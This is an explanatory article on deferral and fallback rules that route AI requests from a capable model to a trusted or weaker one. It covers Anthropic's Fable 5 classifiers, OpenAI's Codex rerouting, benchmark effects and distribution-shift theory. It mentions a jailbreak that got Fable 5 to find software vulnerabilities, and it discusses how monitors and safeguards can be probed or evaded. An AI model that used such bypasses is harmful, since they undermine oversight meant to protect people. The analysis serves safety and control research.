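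The precision a rule needs depends heavily on how bad the harm is. If a harmful act is as bad as 100 failures, a precision of about 14% is enough. The frequency of sensitive tasks also matters. If they were 1% of tasks instead of 10%, the original detector would still catch 80% of them, but it would flag about six routine tasks for each sensitive one. With a harmful act counted as 50 failures, as in the original example, the rule would then do worse than the capable model alone.

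### Fallbacks built against misuse

To guard against misuse, Anthropic and OpenAI have both passed users' requests from a stronger model to a weaker one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company's cybersecurity work had focused mainly on that risk. Anthropic found similar levels of misaligned behaviour in Fable 5's underlying model and in Opus 4.8, so we shouldn't expect Opus 4.8 to be better aligned with the user when it takes over. These cases are therefore evidence about the capability lost in a handover, but not about the benefit of handing over to a better aligned model.

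When a weaker model takes over to prevent misuse, its lack of skill makes the handover safe if the request is dangerous, but makes the answer worse if the request is harmless. An ideal fallback for misuse would therefore be as good as the main model at everything except the dangerous skills. A trusted model that guards against misalignment doesn't need to be weak at anything, so the whole gap in capability is a loss.

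### What happened with Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the fallback to Opus 4.8 covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and suspected *distillation* (collecting a model's answers to train a competing model). The fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and users received a notice each time.

By the cost identity, even a gap of 20 points in every affected session would lower the overall success rate by less than 1 point. But the drop varies widely between users. Somebody who writes marketing copy may never see a fallback, while a biologist at launch would have seen one on almost every professional question, so their success rate on those questions would have dropped by nearly the whole gap between the two models.

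Anthropic has not published the share of these fallbacks that involved harmless requests, but it expected that many would. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway. A wide margin makes it less likely that a harmful request gets through. It also gives some protection against *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model or its safeguards, because a small jailbreak may get a user only as far as the harmless requests in the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model so that it could release the model's other abilities sooner.

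According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check the user's message and everything else the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can cause a fallback.

A single flag can also affect many answers, because in Anthropic's apps the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Suppose each conversation has 20 harmless messages, and a classifier has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one. About 18% of conversations would then have at least one flag. If nobody switched back, the weaker model would answer about 10% of all messages, ten times the rate of false flags. The deferral rate in the cost identity has to count every message the weaker model answers, but that number can't be calculated from Anthropic's figure for sessions.

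Software that uses several agents limits this effect. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that only the agent whose request is blocked moves to Opus 4.8, while the others stay on Fable 5. The guide also covers the price of switching, which corresponds to $c$ in the deferral rule. A model usually stores the conversation it has already processed, but a new model has to process it again. Anthropic charged a tenth of the normal input price for this step, as if Opus 4.8 had already stored the conversation.

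### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a restriction on requests about developing frontier language models. Fortune (2026) reported that the system card described the restriction as "not visible to the user". Fable 5 still replied to these requests, but Anthropic used "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness". Anthropic estimated that the interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

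Even if every affected answer had been useless, average performance would have fallen by only 0.03 points, but the backlash was still strong. Fortune described the complaint as being that people expect a tool to do what they ask or tell them that it won't. A researcher who gets a poor answer from Fable 5 would normally conclude that the idea was bad or the problem was hard. With a hidden safeguard, that conclusion could be wrong, and the researcher couldn't check. People whose requests were never affected would have the same doubt, and the cost identity doesn't capture it.

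Anthropic changed the policy a day after the launch. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users...* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company promised that "flagged requests will visibly fall back to Opus 4.8" and that developers whose software calls the model through its API would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic also apologized, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff."

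*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a longer statement from Anthropic explaining why it first hid the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and produce very few false flags. If this is right, telling users about handovers also reduces capability, because the developer has to hand over more harmless requests to keep the visible safeguard robust. Telling users still seems worthwhile, because a user who knows about a false flag can rephrase the request, complain or use another model.

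### How the Fable safeguards changed

In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic then made the first major change, training a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

Handing over these requests probably added little safety on the requests themselves. Anthropic found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the one attack demonstration that Fable 5 had produced. When two models are equally able to do something dangerous, passing the request from one to the other prevents harm only if the receiving model's own safeguards stop it. The better argument for the new classifier is that it restores the safety margin around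 more dangerous requests.

In August, by contrast, a retrained classifier reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic had consulted experts to rewrite the rules that define risky content, and had described harmless uses in more detail. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results or explain symptoms, and healthcare professionals could use it for more clinical work.

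The loss in performance probably shrank by less than 85%, because the requests that still fell back to Opus 4.8 included ones about virology, toxicology and molecular design, where Fable 5's advantage is likely to be largest. Everyday questions, such as one about a blood test, contributed less to the loss because Opus 4.8 could already answer them well. Anthropic still advises against using Fable models for professional biology research.

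Anthropic has also changed which models receive requests. The table shows where requests go under the current rules, including the rules in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which also covers Opus 5.5.

| Flagged request | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
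| Some frontier model development | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Opus 5 can receive dual-use biology requests, where the same knowledge could serve research or an attack, because Anthropic judges it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that worry Anthropic most. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5 as better than Fable 5 at many other tasks and cheaper to run. This makes it closer to the ideal fallback for misuse, which would be weaker at dangerous work but little or no weaker at anything else.

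Exemptions reduce the loss of capability for the people it would otherwise affect most. At launch, a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers could use Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic now has verification programmes for security work and for life sciences organisations, although the cybersecurity programme doesn't yet include Opus 5.5. Verification adds information that the request doesn't contain, since a vaccine developer and somebody planning an attack may ask the same question about a virus.

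### OpenAI's rerouting

OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex worked in two steps. A fast classifier first decided whether a text concerned cybersecurity, with its threshold set to catch at least 90% of such texts. A slower reasoning model then judged how dangerous the text was. OpenAI used the results to reroute some high-risk traffic and to decide which accounts to investigate.

Experts labelled a set of deliberately difficult examples to test the second step. The reasoning model caught 77.8% of the dangerous user prompts, close to the 80% in the invented example, with a precision of 37.1%. It caught 88.8% of the coding agent's dangerous responses with a precision of 24.1%, so about three in four of those flags were wrong. Precision on ordinary traffic could be higher or lower, because the test set overrepresented borderline cases and earlier failures. OpenAI accepted the false alarms to miss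 fewer dangerous requests. With a harm weight of 50, a precision of 37% would be just below break-even in the worked example. But a serious cyberattack is far worse than 50 failed coding tasks, so a much lower precision could still be acceptable.

Some false flags are unavoidable because requests often don't show the user's intent. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a developer fixing a program or from somebody preparing to attack it. Users could verify their identity to regain full access, and frequent users of high-risk functions had to verify theirs to keep it.

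OpenAI appears to have been late in telling users that it was rerouting their requests. In a thread on its developer forum, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex—the most powerful, interactive, and productive Codex yet*, a user quoted the company as planning to add notifications. A Hacker News post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, includes a log from February 2026 in which GPT-5.2 produced the response. The poster reported that the rerouting was happening again even after verification, and that the difference in quality was easy to notice. This is one person's account, so it is weak evidence of how often verified users had the problem.

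OpenAI's later design for GPT-5.6 reduces the need to switch models. According to OpenAI's help pages, a flagged request goes through an additional automated check, and the original model's answer continues if the check finds it safe. While waiting, the user may get the option to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, which is faster but less capable. Codex doesn't make that switch silently. Many false flags should therefore delay the user without reducing capability. After a large number of risky-looking requests, however, OpenAI may temporarily check, and so delay, every request from the same account, including those unrelated to security or biology.

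According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, developers who use its API may instead get an error message and temporarily lose access to the model if suspicious activity exceeds a threshold. If a developer's software doesn't identify its individual users, the whole organisation may lose access.

### What outside testers could measure

Independent testers had trouble measuring Fable 5's capability because some of its answers came from Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how they handled this. Artificial Analysis, which runs an index of ten tests, included Opus 4.8's answers in its score. About 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, fell back to Opus 4.8. Vals AI published one score with the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic required 30-day retention of all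 prompts, and the foundation didn't want to expose its private questions.

The two scores from Vals AI show that a small change in an average can include a large loss on one benchmark. On its overall index, Fable 5 scored 75.14% with fallback answers and 74.92% without them, a difference of 0.22 points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

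The GPQA result also gives a rough measure of the weaker model's usefulness. If Fable 5 answered 55.56% of the questions correctly, it refused at most 44.44%. Opus 4.8 correctly answered 37.62% of all the questions, so it got at least about 85% of the refused ones right. Even if Fable 5 would have answered all of those correctly, handing them over lowered the score by less than 7 points, while refusing them outright lowered it by more than 37.

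Outside testers could not measure exactly how much capability is lost by handing over. They would have needed Fable 5's success rate on the cases it did not complete, and they could not use Mythos 5 as a substitute because Anthropic had not released it publicly. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8 was 17.6%. The 5.2-point difference does not measure the capability lost in a handover, because the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others.

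Opus 4.8's own pass rate, 15.8%, is a better starting point. It is 7 percentage points lower than Fable 5's. If the gap is the same on the diverted tasks, and the safeguards diverted about 15% of all tasks, the handovers lowered the overall pass rate by about 1 point. The evaluators reported that about 35% of tasks were diverted, which would make the loss about 2.5 points. But the overall pass rate of 22.0% is consistent with the other two figures only if the share is about 15%.

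A score for Fable 5 also goes out of date quickly, because Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, as it did in June and August. The same model name then refers to a different mixture of two models. Testing the capable model without its safeguards would give a more stable score, but for a system that most customers can't use.

### Fallback or refusal

Anthropic's main argument for the fallback is that an answer from Opus 4.8 is a far better experience than a refusal from Fable 5. The GPQA result supports this for exam questions. The deferral rule's costs give a more general test. A refusal leaves the task undone, which costs 1, and does no harm. A fallback costs $e_{\text{trusted}} + Hq_{\text{trusted}}$, so it is better than a refusal whenever

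$$e_{\text{trusted}} + Hq_{\text{trusted}} < 1.$$

For sensitive tasks in the worked example, the left side is 0.35, so the fallback is clearly better if a failed attempt is no worse than no attempt. But a wrong answer can waste hours before anyone notices it. If a failed attempt is $w$ times as bad as an undone task, the condition becomes $0.30w + 0.05 < 1$, and a refusal is better once $w$ is above about 3.2.

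Complaints about unpredictability are partly about $w$. A user who gets a refusal knows to try another approach, but one who gets an answer from a weaker model may not realise that it needs more checking. If a program sends 1,000 similar requests and the classifier flags 50, the results come from two models with different strengths and habits. A developer who later finds that 3% of the results are poor has to work out which model produced them before trying to fix them.

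A visible label on each answer solves much of this for a person who reads every answer, but less for software, which has to look for the label. In Claude Code, the log recorded the switch separately from the answer, so testers had to search for it. Bricken and colleagues warn that developers who record the model they requested instead of the one that answered will have wrong statistics whenever a fallback occurs. If a classifier blocks a request before any output appears, a streamed response starts with the weaker model's words, and the reliable evidence of a switch is in the usage record attached to the final message.

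Letting users choose is better than imposing one option on everyone, because $w$ differs between users. A student may be happy with a slightly weaker explanation of cell division. A company that compares thousands of drug trial summaries may prefer 50 missing summaries to 50 written by a different model. The switching setting in Anthropic's apps already gives users this choice. Developers have it too, because the API refuses a flagged request unless they have configured a fallback.

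## How the rules fail when cases change

The guarantees and trade-offs described so far assume that the mix of cases is the same in use as in testing. The earlier agent, for example, fails on 2% of the tasks it keeps. Database tasks make up 5% of those tasks, and it fails on 20% of them. If the company starts a big migration project and database tasks grow to 25% of the tasks the agent keeps, its overall error rate on kept tasks rises to about 5.8%, even though the models and the rule haven't changed.

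This is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a designer fits a rule on and the cases it is later used on. Things other than the mix of requests can also change.

### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Example | What fails | What still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kinds of request | Customers start asking for database migrations | Error limits and deferral caps set on the old mix | The case-by-case comparison, wherever its probabilities are accurate |
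| The link between a request and the right answer | A scratch folder becomes the only home of the backups | Every guarantee that relies on the old labels | Nothing on the affected cases, until new labels arrive |
| The capable model | An update makes it more confident | Thresholds on its confidence, and estimates of its failures and harm | Estimates for the trusted model |
| The trusted model's relative skill | The company replaces it with a cheaper version | The comparison between the two models | A limit on errors among the cases the capable model keeps |

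A change in the kinds of request that arrive, which statisticians call *covariate shift*, does the least damage in theory. The best rule decides each case separately, so it stays the best rule however common each case becomes. A threshold with a statistical guarantee is more fragile, because the guarantee only limits the average error rate over the old mix of requests. If no kind of task becomes more than $k$ times as common among the cases kept, the error rate can grow at most $k$-fold. In the example, database tasks became five times as common, so the error rate could not have passed 10%. If a kind of task was missing from the calibration data, no value of $k$ is large enough, so this bound does not apply.

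A change is harder to notice when the requests stay the same but the right response to them is different. For example, a command to empty a scratch folder looks the same after somebody moves the backups there, but following it would now delete them. A company that monitors only incoming requests would miss this change.

The last two changes often happen together. When a developer improves the capable model, the trusted model becomes worse by comparison. A confidence threshold fitted to the new capable model could then meet its error limit while every handover does more damage, because selective risk excludes what happens after a handover. Consistency doesn't protect against any of the four changes, since it only describes how a rule performs on the distribution its training data came from.

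### Learned rules on unfamiliar inputs

In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) tested how trained deferral rules perform when inputs differ from the training data. They compared two learned rules with five measures of a classifier's uncertainty, using about 101,000 photographs of the back of the eye, roughly 3% of which showed glaucoma. One of the learned rules used a Bayes-consistent and realizable $\mathcal{H}$-consistent surrogate loss from Mao and colleagues.

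Both learned rules had trouble even on ordinary test images. Accuracy on the kept images rose at first, then fell once one rule was handing over about 15% of the images and the other about 40%. One rule had learned the shortcut of handing over mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not the classifier would have got them right. When the researchers added visual noise, the same rule consistently handed over images the classifier would have got right. Two of the five uncertainty measures still worked as intended on the noisy images.

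Jitkrittum and colleagues found the opposite. When they made rare image categories more common, a learned rule beat a confidence threshold. Those categories were present in the training data, whereas noise was new to the glaucoma classifiers. However, the glaucoma study covers only two learned rules and one dataset, and deferring based on uncertainty has limits too. On photographs from a different camera, no classifier was accurate enough for a meaningful comparison of deferral rules.

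Some routers for language models work well when the subject changes. *LLM Router* (2026) describes one that bases its choice on a model's internal activity as that model processes the prompt. When trained on science and engineering questions and tested on the humanities and social sciences, the router lost only 0.74 percentage points of accuracy. However, the questions all came from the same benchmark, so their format stayed the same. Moslem and Kelleher report that few of the routing methods they surveyed were explicitly tested on a changing stream of requests.

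### A baseline chosen with hindsight

A safety router is most useful on requests unlike those its designers have seen. Researchers usually test it on such requests by comparing it with the best single model, which a company could use for every request instead. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, show that how researchers pick that model can determine whether the router appears to work.

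Their main data come from HELM Safety, a public collection of test results. It contains the answers of 44 models to 393 requests in seven categories of harm, and two AI judges had graded every answer. Bhatti and Vaddina compared two ways of choosing the baseline:

- The *honest baseline* is the model with the lowest rate of harmful answers on the training requests. A company could choose it before launch.
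- The *hindsight baseline* is the model with the lowest rate on the test requests. Nobody could choose it in advance, because that would require the test labels.

The hindsight baseline can never do worse than the honest one on the test requests. The difference between their harm rates is the extra harm from having to choose without the answers. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* had already proved the direction of this bias for accuracy, and the new work measured its size for harm.

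The number of extra harmful answers depended on how the researchers divided the data. With random splits, the test requests came from the same categories as the training requests, and there were 0.3 to 3 extra harmful answers per 100 requests. When the researchers held out whole categories for testing, there were 4.5 to 11.3. A model that resists requests for malware and fraud may still reproduce copyrighted text, and nobody can learn this from its responses to malware and fraud requests.

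The table shows average rates of harmful answers with categories held out. The researchers drew 200 random pools for each of the smaller sizes. The figures come from a separate run, so the gap for two models differs slightly from the range above.

| Models to choose from | Hindsight baseline | Honest baseline | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
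| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The router does worse than the hindsight baseline at every size. It could not have done better than that baseline with all 44 models, because for each set of held-out requests at least one model never gave a harmful answer. The router does slightly better than the honest baseline on average, but the median difference is zero.

The median is zero because the router had mostly stopped routing. It scored model $i$ on request $x$ with a mixture,

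$$s_i(x) = \lambda\,p_i(x) + (1-\lambda)\,\bar{p}_i,$$

where $p_i(x)$ is the predicted chance of a harmful answer to that request and $\bar{p}_i$ is the model's average over all requests. At $\lambda=0$ the request has no influence, and the same model answers everything. Tuning on the training data chose $\lambda=0$ every time for pools of three, five and 44 models, and in four cases out of five for pairs. In 82% to 91% of the combinations of pool and test set, the router served the honest baseline's own model on every request. Nearly all of its average gain came from sometimes picking a different single model, not from matching models to requests.

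The same method looked much better under random splits. The router then sent requests to more than one model in most pools, and on average it beat even the hindsight baseline. Given one harmful and one harmless answer by the same model, the router's predictions ranked the harmful one as riskier about 86% of the time under random splits, compared with 65% when categories were held out and 50% for guessing.

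The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The held-out penalty was large only on HELM Safety. On AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools, it rose from 0.003–0.004 to 0.027–0.028 when whole groups of tasks were held out. Only three of seven safety datasets passed a test, set in advance, for a larger penalty under held-out splits. On HELM Safety, removing the copyright category cut the extra penalty of held-out categories for pairs of models from 0.041 to 0.011. The penalty also depended on the judges. With all 44 models, it was 0.113 when either judge's verdict counted as harm and 0.012 under the GPT judge alone.

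A deferral rule should be compared with always using whichever model, the capable one or the trusted one, would have done better alone on earlier cases. The rule should beat that baseline on kinds of task that its designer left out of training. Testing it on random tasks left out from every category only measures how well it will work if no new kinds of task appear.

Harm rates also don't show how often a model refuses harmless requests. Of the 44 models, the one with the lowest harm rate refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. A designer who looked only at harm might choose it as the trusted model and hand everything over to it.

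### Rejecting cases that the training data leave open

A rule can abstain on a new kind of request even if it was trained on no examples of that kind. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a guarantee that holds however much the new cases differ from the training cases. They call the framework *PQ learning*, after the distribution $P$ of the training cases and the distribution $Q$ of the new ones.

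The designer has labelled cases from $P$ but only unlabelled ones from $Q$. For a deferral rule, the label might be whether the capable model handled the case safely. A company can collect thousands of new requests in a day, but judging what an agent did with each takes much longer.

The algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Fit an ordinary classifier $h$ to $n$ labelled cases.
2. Collect $n$ unlabelled new cases.
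3. Search the same family of classifiers for one that agrees with $h$ on every labelled case but disagrees with it on as many of the new cases as possible.
4. Reject all cases, including future ones, on which the two classifiers disagree.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on the remaining cases. Stop when no such classifier disagrees with $h$ on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new cases.

Suppose an agent has safely deleted folders of up to 1 GB and caused damage whenever it deleted one above 10 GB. The classifiers are cut-offs by folder size. Any cut-off between 1 and 10 GB fits these records, and $h$ might put it at 5 GB. If many new requests involve folders of 3 GB, a cut-off at 2 GB fits the old data equally well but classifies them all differently from $h$. Rejectron therefore rejects those requests, and they would go to the trusted model.

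El-Yaniv and Wiener's learner abstains whenever there is any disagreement. Rejectron uses the new cases to find the disagreements that affect many of them and ignores the rest. Each round rejects more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the new cases, so there are at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds.

An ordinary learning algorithm can do the search in step 3. The designer builds an artificial training set in which each labelled case appears $n+1$ times with $h$'s answer, and each remaining new case appears once with the opposite of $h$'s answer. The classifier with the fewest errors on this set is the one step 3 requires. The learner has to tolerate contradictory labels, which can make training slow. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, later found a method that needs only a learner that can handle one-sided noise, where only one of the two labels can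 be wrong.

### The two bounds

The proof assumes that some classifier $f$ in the family is right on every case, old and new. $f$ agrees with $h$ on all the labelled cases, because both are right there. If $h$ were wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new cases and Rejectron had kept those cases, step 3 could have found $f$, so the algorithm could not have stopped. Rejectron also never rejects a labelled case, which makes it unlikely to reject many other cases of the same kind.

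With probability at least $1-\delta$, two bounds hold together:

$$P_{x\sim Q}(h \text{ is wrong and keeps } x) \leq 2\varepsilon^*, \qquad P_{x\sim P}(h \text{ rejects } x) \leq \varepsilon^*,$$

$$\text{where}\quad \varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $d$ is the *VC dimension*, which measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. The first bound limits mistakes on new cases, and the second limits unnecessary rejections, but only for cases like the old ones. No method could guarantee keeping a fixed share of the new cases, since all of them might be unfamiliar. The share of new cases rejected is at most $\varepsilon^*$ plus the *total variation distance* between $P$ and $Q$, which runs from 0 when the two distributions are identical to 1 when they have no cases in common.

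These bounds need a lot of data to be useful. With $d=10$, $\delta=5\%$ and 100,000 cases of each type, $\varepsilon^*$ is about 10%, so the bound on errors is about 20%. With ten million cases, the bound on errors falls to 2.3%. The formula would usually give no useful number for modern neural networks, which are far more flexible than a family with $d=10$. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the bound's slow decrease, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, is unavoidable in their framework.

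The first bound also covers errors as a share of all new cases, whereas selective risk is the error rate among only the cases the rule keeps. If the rule keeps a tenth of new cases, a 2% bound allows up to a fifth of the kept cases to be wrong.

Because the guarantee assumes that one $f$ is right throughout, it covers any new mix of requests but not a change in which label is correct for a given request. If the label is whether the capable model acts safely, updating the model changes the labels, so the designer has to collect new ones. A language model may also act safely on one attempt at a request and not on the next, so even the best classifier in the family may be wrong on some share $\eta$ of cases. In the worst case, no method can then keep both the error rate on new cases and the rejection rate on old ones below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$, which is 5% when $\eta=2\%$.

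The need for unlabelled cases is less of a burden than it sounds, and these cases can reveal problems that confidence scores miss. In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier on eight lowercase letters, then found images it got wrong and added thousands of nearly identical copies to the test set. SelectiveNet, an existing method for abstaining, failed against this attack because it decides what to reject without using the test cases. A simplified version of Rejectron that uses no labels kept errors low while rejecting few ordinary letters. This version trains a second classifier to tell new cases from old ones and rejects those that are clearly new. An agent could face the same problem without an attacker, for example if a popular script sent it the same badly worded request thousands of times.

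### The guarantee ends at the handover

Both PQ bounds cover only the classifier's own cases. In a deferral system, the trusted model has to handle the rejected ones, and the bounds don't limit its errors. Suppose a rule keeps 70% of new requests, with errors on at most 2% of all new requests, and hands the other 30% to the trusted model. If the trusted model fails on 60% of those, the whole system fails on up to 20% of requests, even though the guarantee still holds.

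The capable model might have done better than the trusted model on the cases it handed over. Rejectron rejects a case when the training data don't settle the answer, so a rejection doesn't show that the capable model would get it wrong. The trusted model usually has the same gap, because people trust it for its record on earlier tasks, and that record may contain nothing like the new request.

A different version of the theory makes this assumption easier to see. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, put a fixed price $\alpha$ on each abstention, as Chow did, and count a mistake as 1. Their method considers every classifier that fits the training data and chooses when to abstain so that the worst possible loss is as small as it can be. The expected loss is then at most

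$$\alpha\,\lVert P-Q\rVert_{TV} + \frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n},$$

where the first term contains the total variation distance. The second term shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, apart from a logarithm, so this bound is much tighter than the PQ ones.

Suppose 10% of new requests are of a kind missing from the training data, while the rest follow the old pattern. The designer sets $\alpha=0.3$ because the trusted model fails on 30% of ordinary tasks. With $d=10$ and $n=100{,}000$, the theorem's bound is $0.030+0.004$, or 3.4%. But if the trusted model fails on 80% of the unfamiliar requests, handing those over produces failures on 8% of all requests. The theorem is still correct, but $\alpha$ was too low for the unfamiliar requests. To use the theorem for a deferral rule, a designer would need a limit on the trusted model's loss on those requests, for which there are no labels.

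Labelling even a small random sample of the rejected cases would help more here than a better rejection algorithm. If the trusted model fails on 80 of 100 sampled cases, the designer knows that handing over isn't a safe default for that kind of request, and can have the system decline it or ask a person. Agents are harder to handle because their own actions determine which cases come next. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends the PQ approach to such sequences.

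### When the capable model changes

A router that has learned the strengths of one set of models goes out of date when a provider adds, removes or updates a model, a problem Moslem and Kelleher call *router staleness*. Some methods avoid full retraining by describing each model through features that designers can also obtain for a new one. Designers still have to run the new model on some inputs to get those features.

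Lee and Wong (2026) propose a continuous version of this in *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets*. Their system runs a small random share of requests on every approved model, in what they call a *shadow audit*, and scores all the answers. It periodically refits the router using only the most recent audits.

How far back to look is a trade-off. For a window of the last $W$ requests and an audit rate $\rho$, the error in the router's estimates is at most about

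$$C\sqrt{\frac{s}{\rho W}} + \text{the total change within the window},$$

where $s$ is the number of features that matter and $C$ is a constant, apart from a logarithmic factor. Doubling the window cuts the first term by about 30% but leaves results from before an update in the data for longer. More frequent audits reduce the first term without this drawback, but somebody has to pay for the extra runs and score them.

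In a simulated test, the router handled 4,800 requests. Both the models and the mix of requests changed after request 1,600 and again after request 3,200. 28% of requests were audited, and the router was refitted every 200 requests on the latest 700. It achieved roughly 97–98% of the value of a router that always had the true averages, and after the changes it did better than a router left unchanged from the start. The simulation assumes that only seven of 28 features affect quality, which favors the method, and real updates may be messier.

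Audits of this size would be much less useful for tracking harm. Auditing 28% of a window of 700 requests covers about 196 of them. In the earlier worked example, about 20 of those would be sensitive tasks, and a capable model that does harm on 1% of sensitive tasks would commit an average of 0.2 harmful acts among them. If an update doubled the harm rate, most audits would still contain no harmful acts.

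Lee and Wong's treatment of uncertainty is a partial answer. Their router uses a cautious estimate of each model's quality, with a wider margin for newly deployed models until enough audits arrive. A deferral rule could do the same after an update by assuming that the new version has a high harm rate and sending more of the sensitive tasks to the weaker model. Those tasks would return to the capable model as targeted tests on them reduced the uncertainty. Capability would temporarily drop after every release, just when customers expect an improvement.

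### When the receiver changes

Research on receivers whose performance changes has mostly studied people, who get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy patients in the early morning but 71.7% in the late morning. A fixed rule would send them the same kinds of cases at both times.

The best rule now depends on the time $t$. If deferring has no cost, it hands over when

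$$P_t(\text{expert right} \mid x) \geq P(\text{classifier right} \mid x).$$

Mou and colleagues trained two versions. One has a separate "defer" score for each position in a sequence of cases, such as the tenth image of a session. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one case to the next. The network's input includes whether the expert was right the last time the system consulted them.

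In the main test, a classifier sorted images into ten categories and could defer to simulated experts, whose accuracy rose and fell along curves taken from three real annotators.

| Method | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning to defer | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Separate score for each position | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Recurrent network | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
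| Recurrent network without feedback | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers. Each annotator gave only 200 answers, though, too few to distinguish the third annotator's gain from chance. Both versions also beat ordinary learning to defer on chest X-rays and abusive posts, again with simulated experts. For the X-rays, the researchers exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart.

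Most of the benefit came from learning the daily pattern, as the last row shows. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers reduced the benefit by at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback helped more when an expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but it still added only 0.58 points for the first annotator after a 15-point drop.

That is discouraging for handoffs to trusted models, which don't tire on a schedule. Their relative skill is more likely to change abruptly, when a company changes the model version or removes a tool. A rule could not learn such a change from past sessions, so it would have to rely on feedback, the part of the method that contributed least.

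Feedback is also limited because the system learns about the expert only from the cases it defers, as Mou and colleagues acknowledge. If it rates the expert as unreliable and stops deferring, it gets no evidence that the expert has recovered. The same could happen after a company fixes a fault in its trusted model, and the capable model would keep tasks it should now hand over.

The rule can even cause the change. In a user study where people handled the deferred cases, *Too Much of the Same* (2026) found that a rule which deferred mostly one class of case made participants less accurate on that class, possibly because long runs of the same answer led them to switch to a wrong one. A trusted model that starts a new conversation for each case should be less prone to this, but one that works through a queue in a single conversation might not be.

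### Learning while the rule is in use

*Online* learning to defer updates the rule after every case instead of training it once. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) covers a system in which experts come and go and their reliability can change. For each case, the system receives a list of available experts and either answers or defers to one of them. It then learns only whether the option it chose was right.

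The system avoids the blind spot by *exploring*. In round $t$ it picks an option at random with probability $\gamma_t$, and otherwise takes the one with the highest score. It gives extra weight to results from options it rarely chooses, which keeps its estimates correct on average, and then adjusts its scores slightly.

The guarantee concerns *regret*, the difference between the system's total loss over $T$ rounds and that of the best fixed rule in hindsight. Dang and colleagues prove that expected regret grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$, so the upper limit on average regret per round shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/3}$. Cutting that limit to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many rounds. If one option is almost always clearly the best, the bound on total regret improves to $\sqrt{T}$, and 100 times as many rounds are enough.

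These results assume that the scores are linear functions of the input and that a single linear rule does as well on the surrogate loss as choosing a different linear rule for each case. The sequence of cases can be arbitrary, but it must not depend on what the system does. An attacker who watches the rule and adapts would break that assumption.

The comparison with a fixed rule is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose the trusted model is better in January, worse in February and better again in March. A fixed rule that can't tell the months apart must choose one model for the whole period, so a system could have zero regret against it and still choose the wrong model for a month. Dang and colleagues allow the date as an input, but a linear score can use it to switch models only once.

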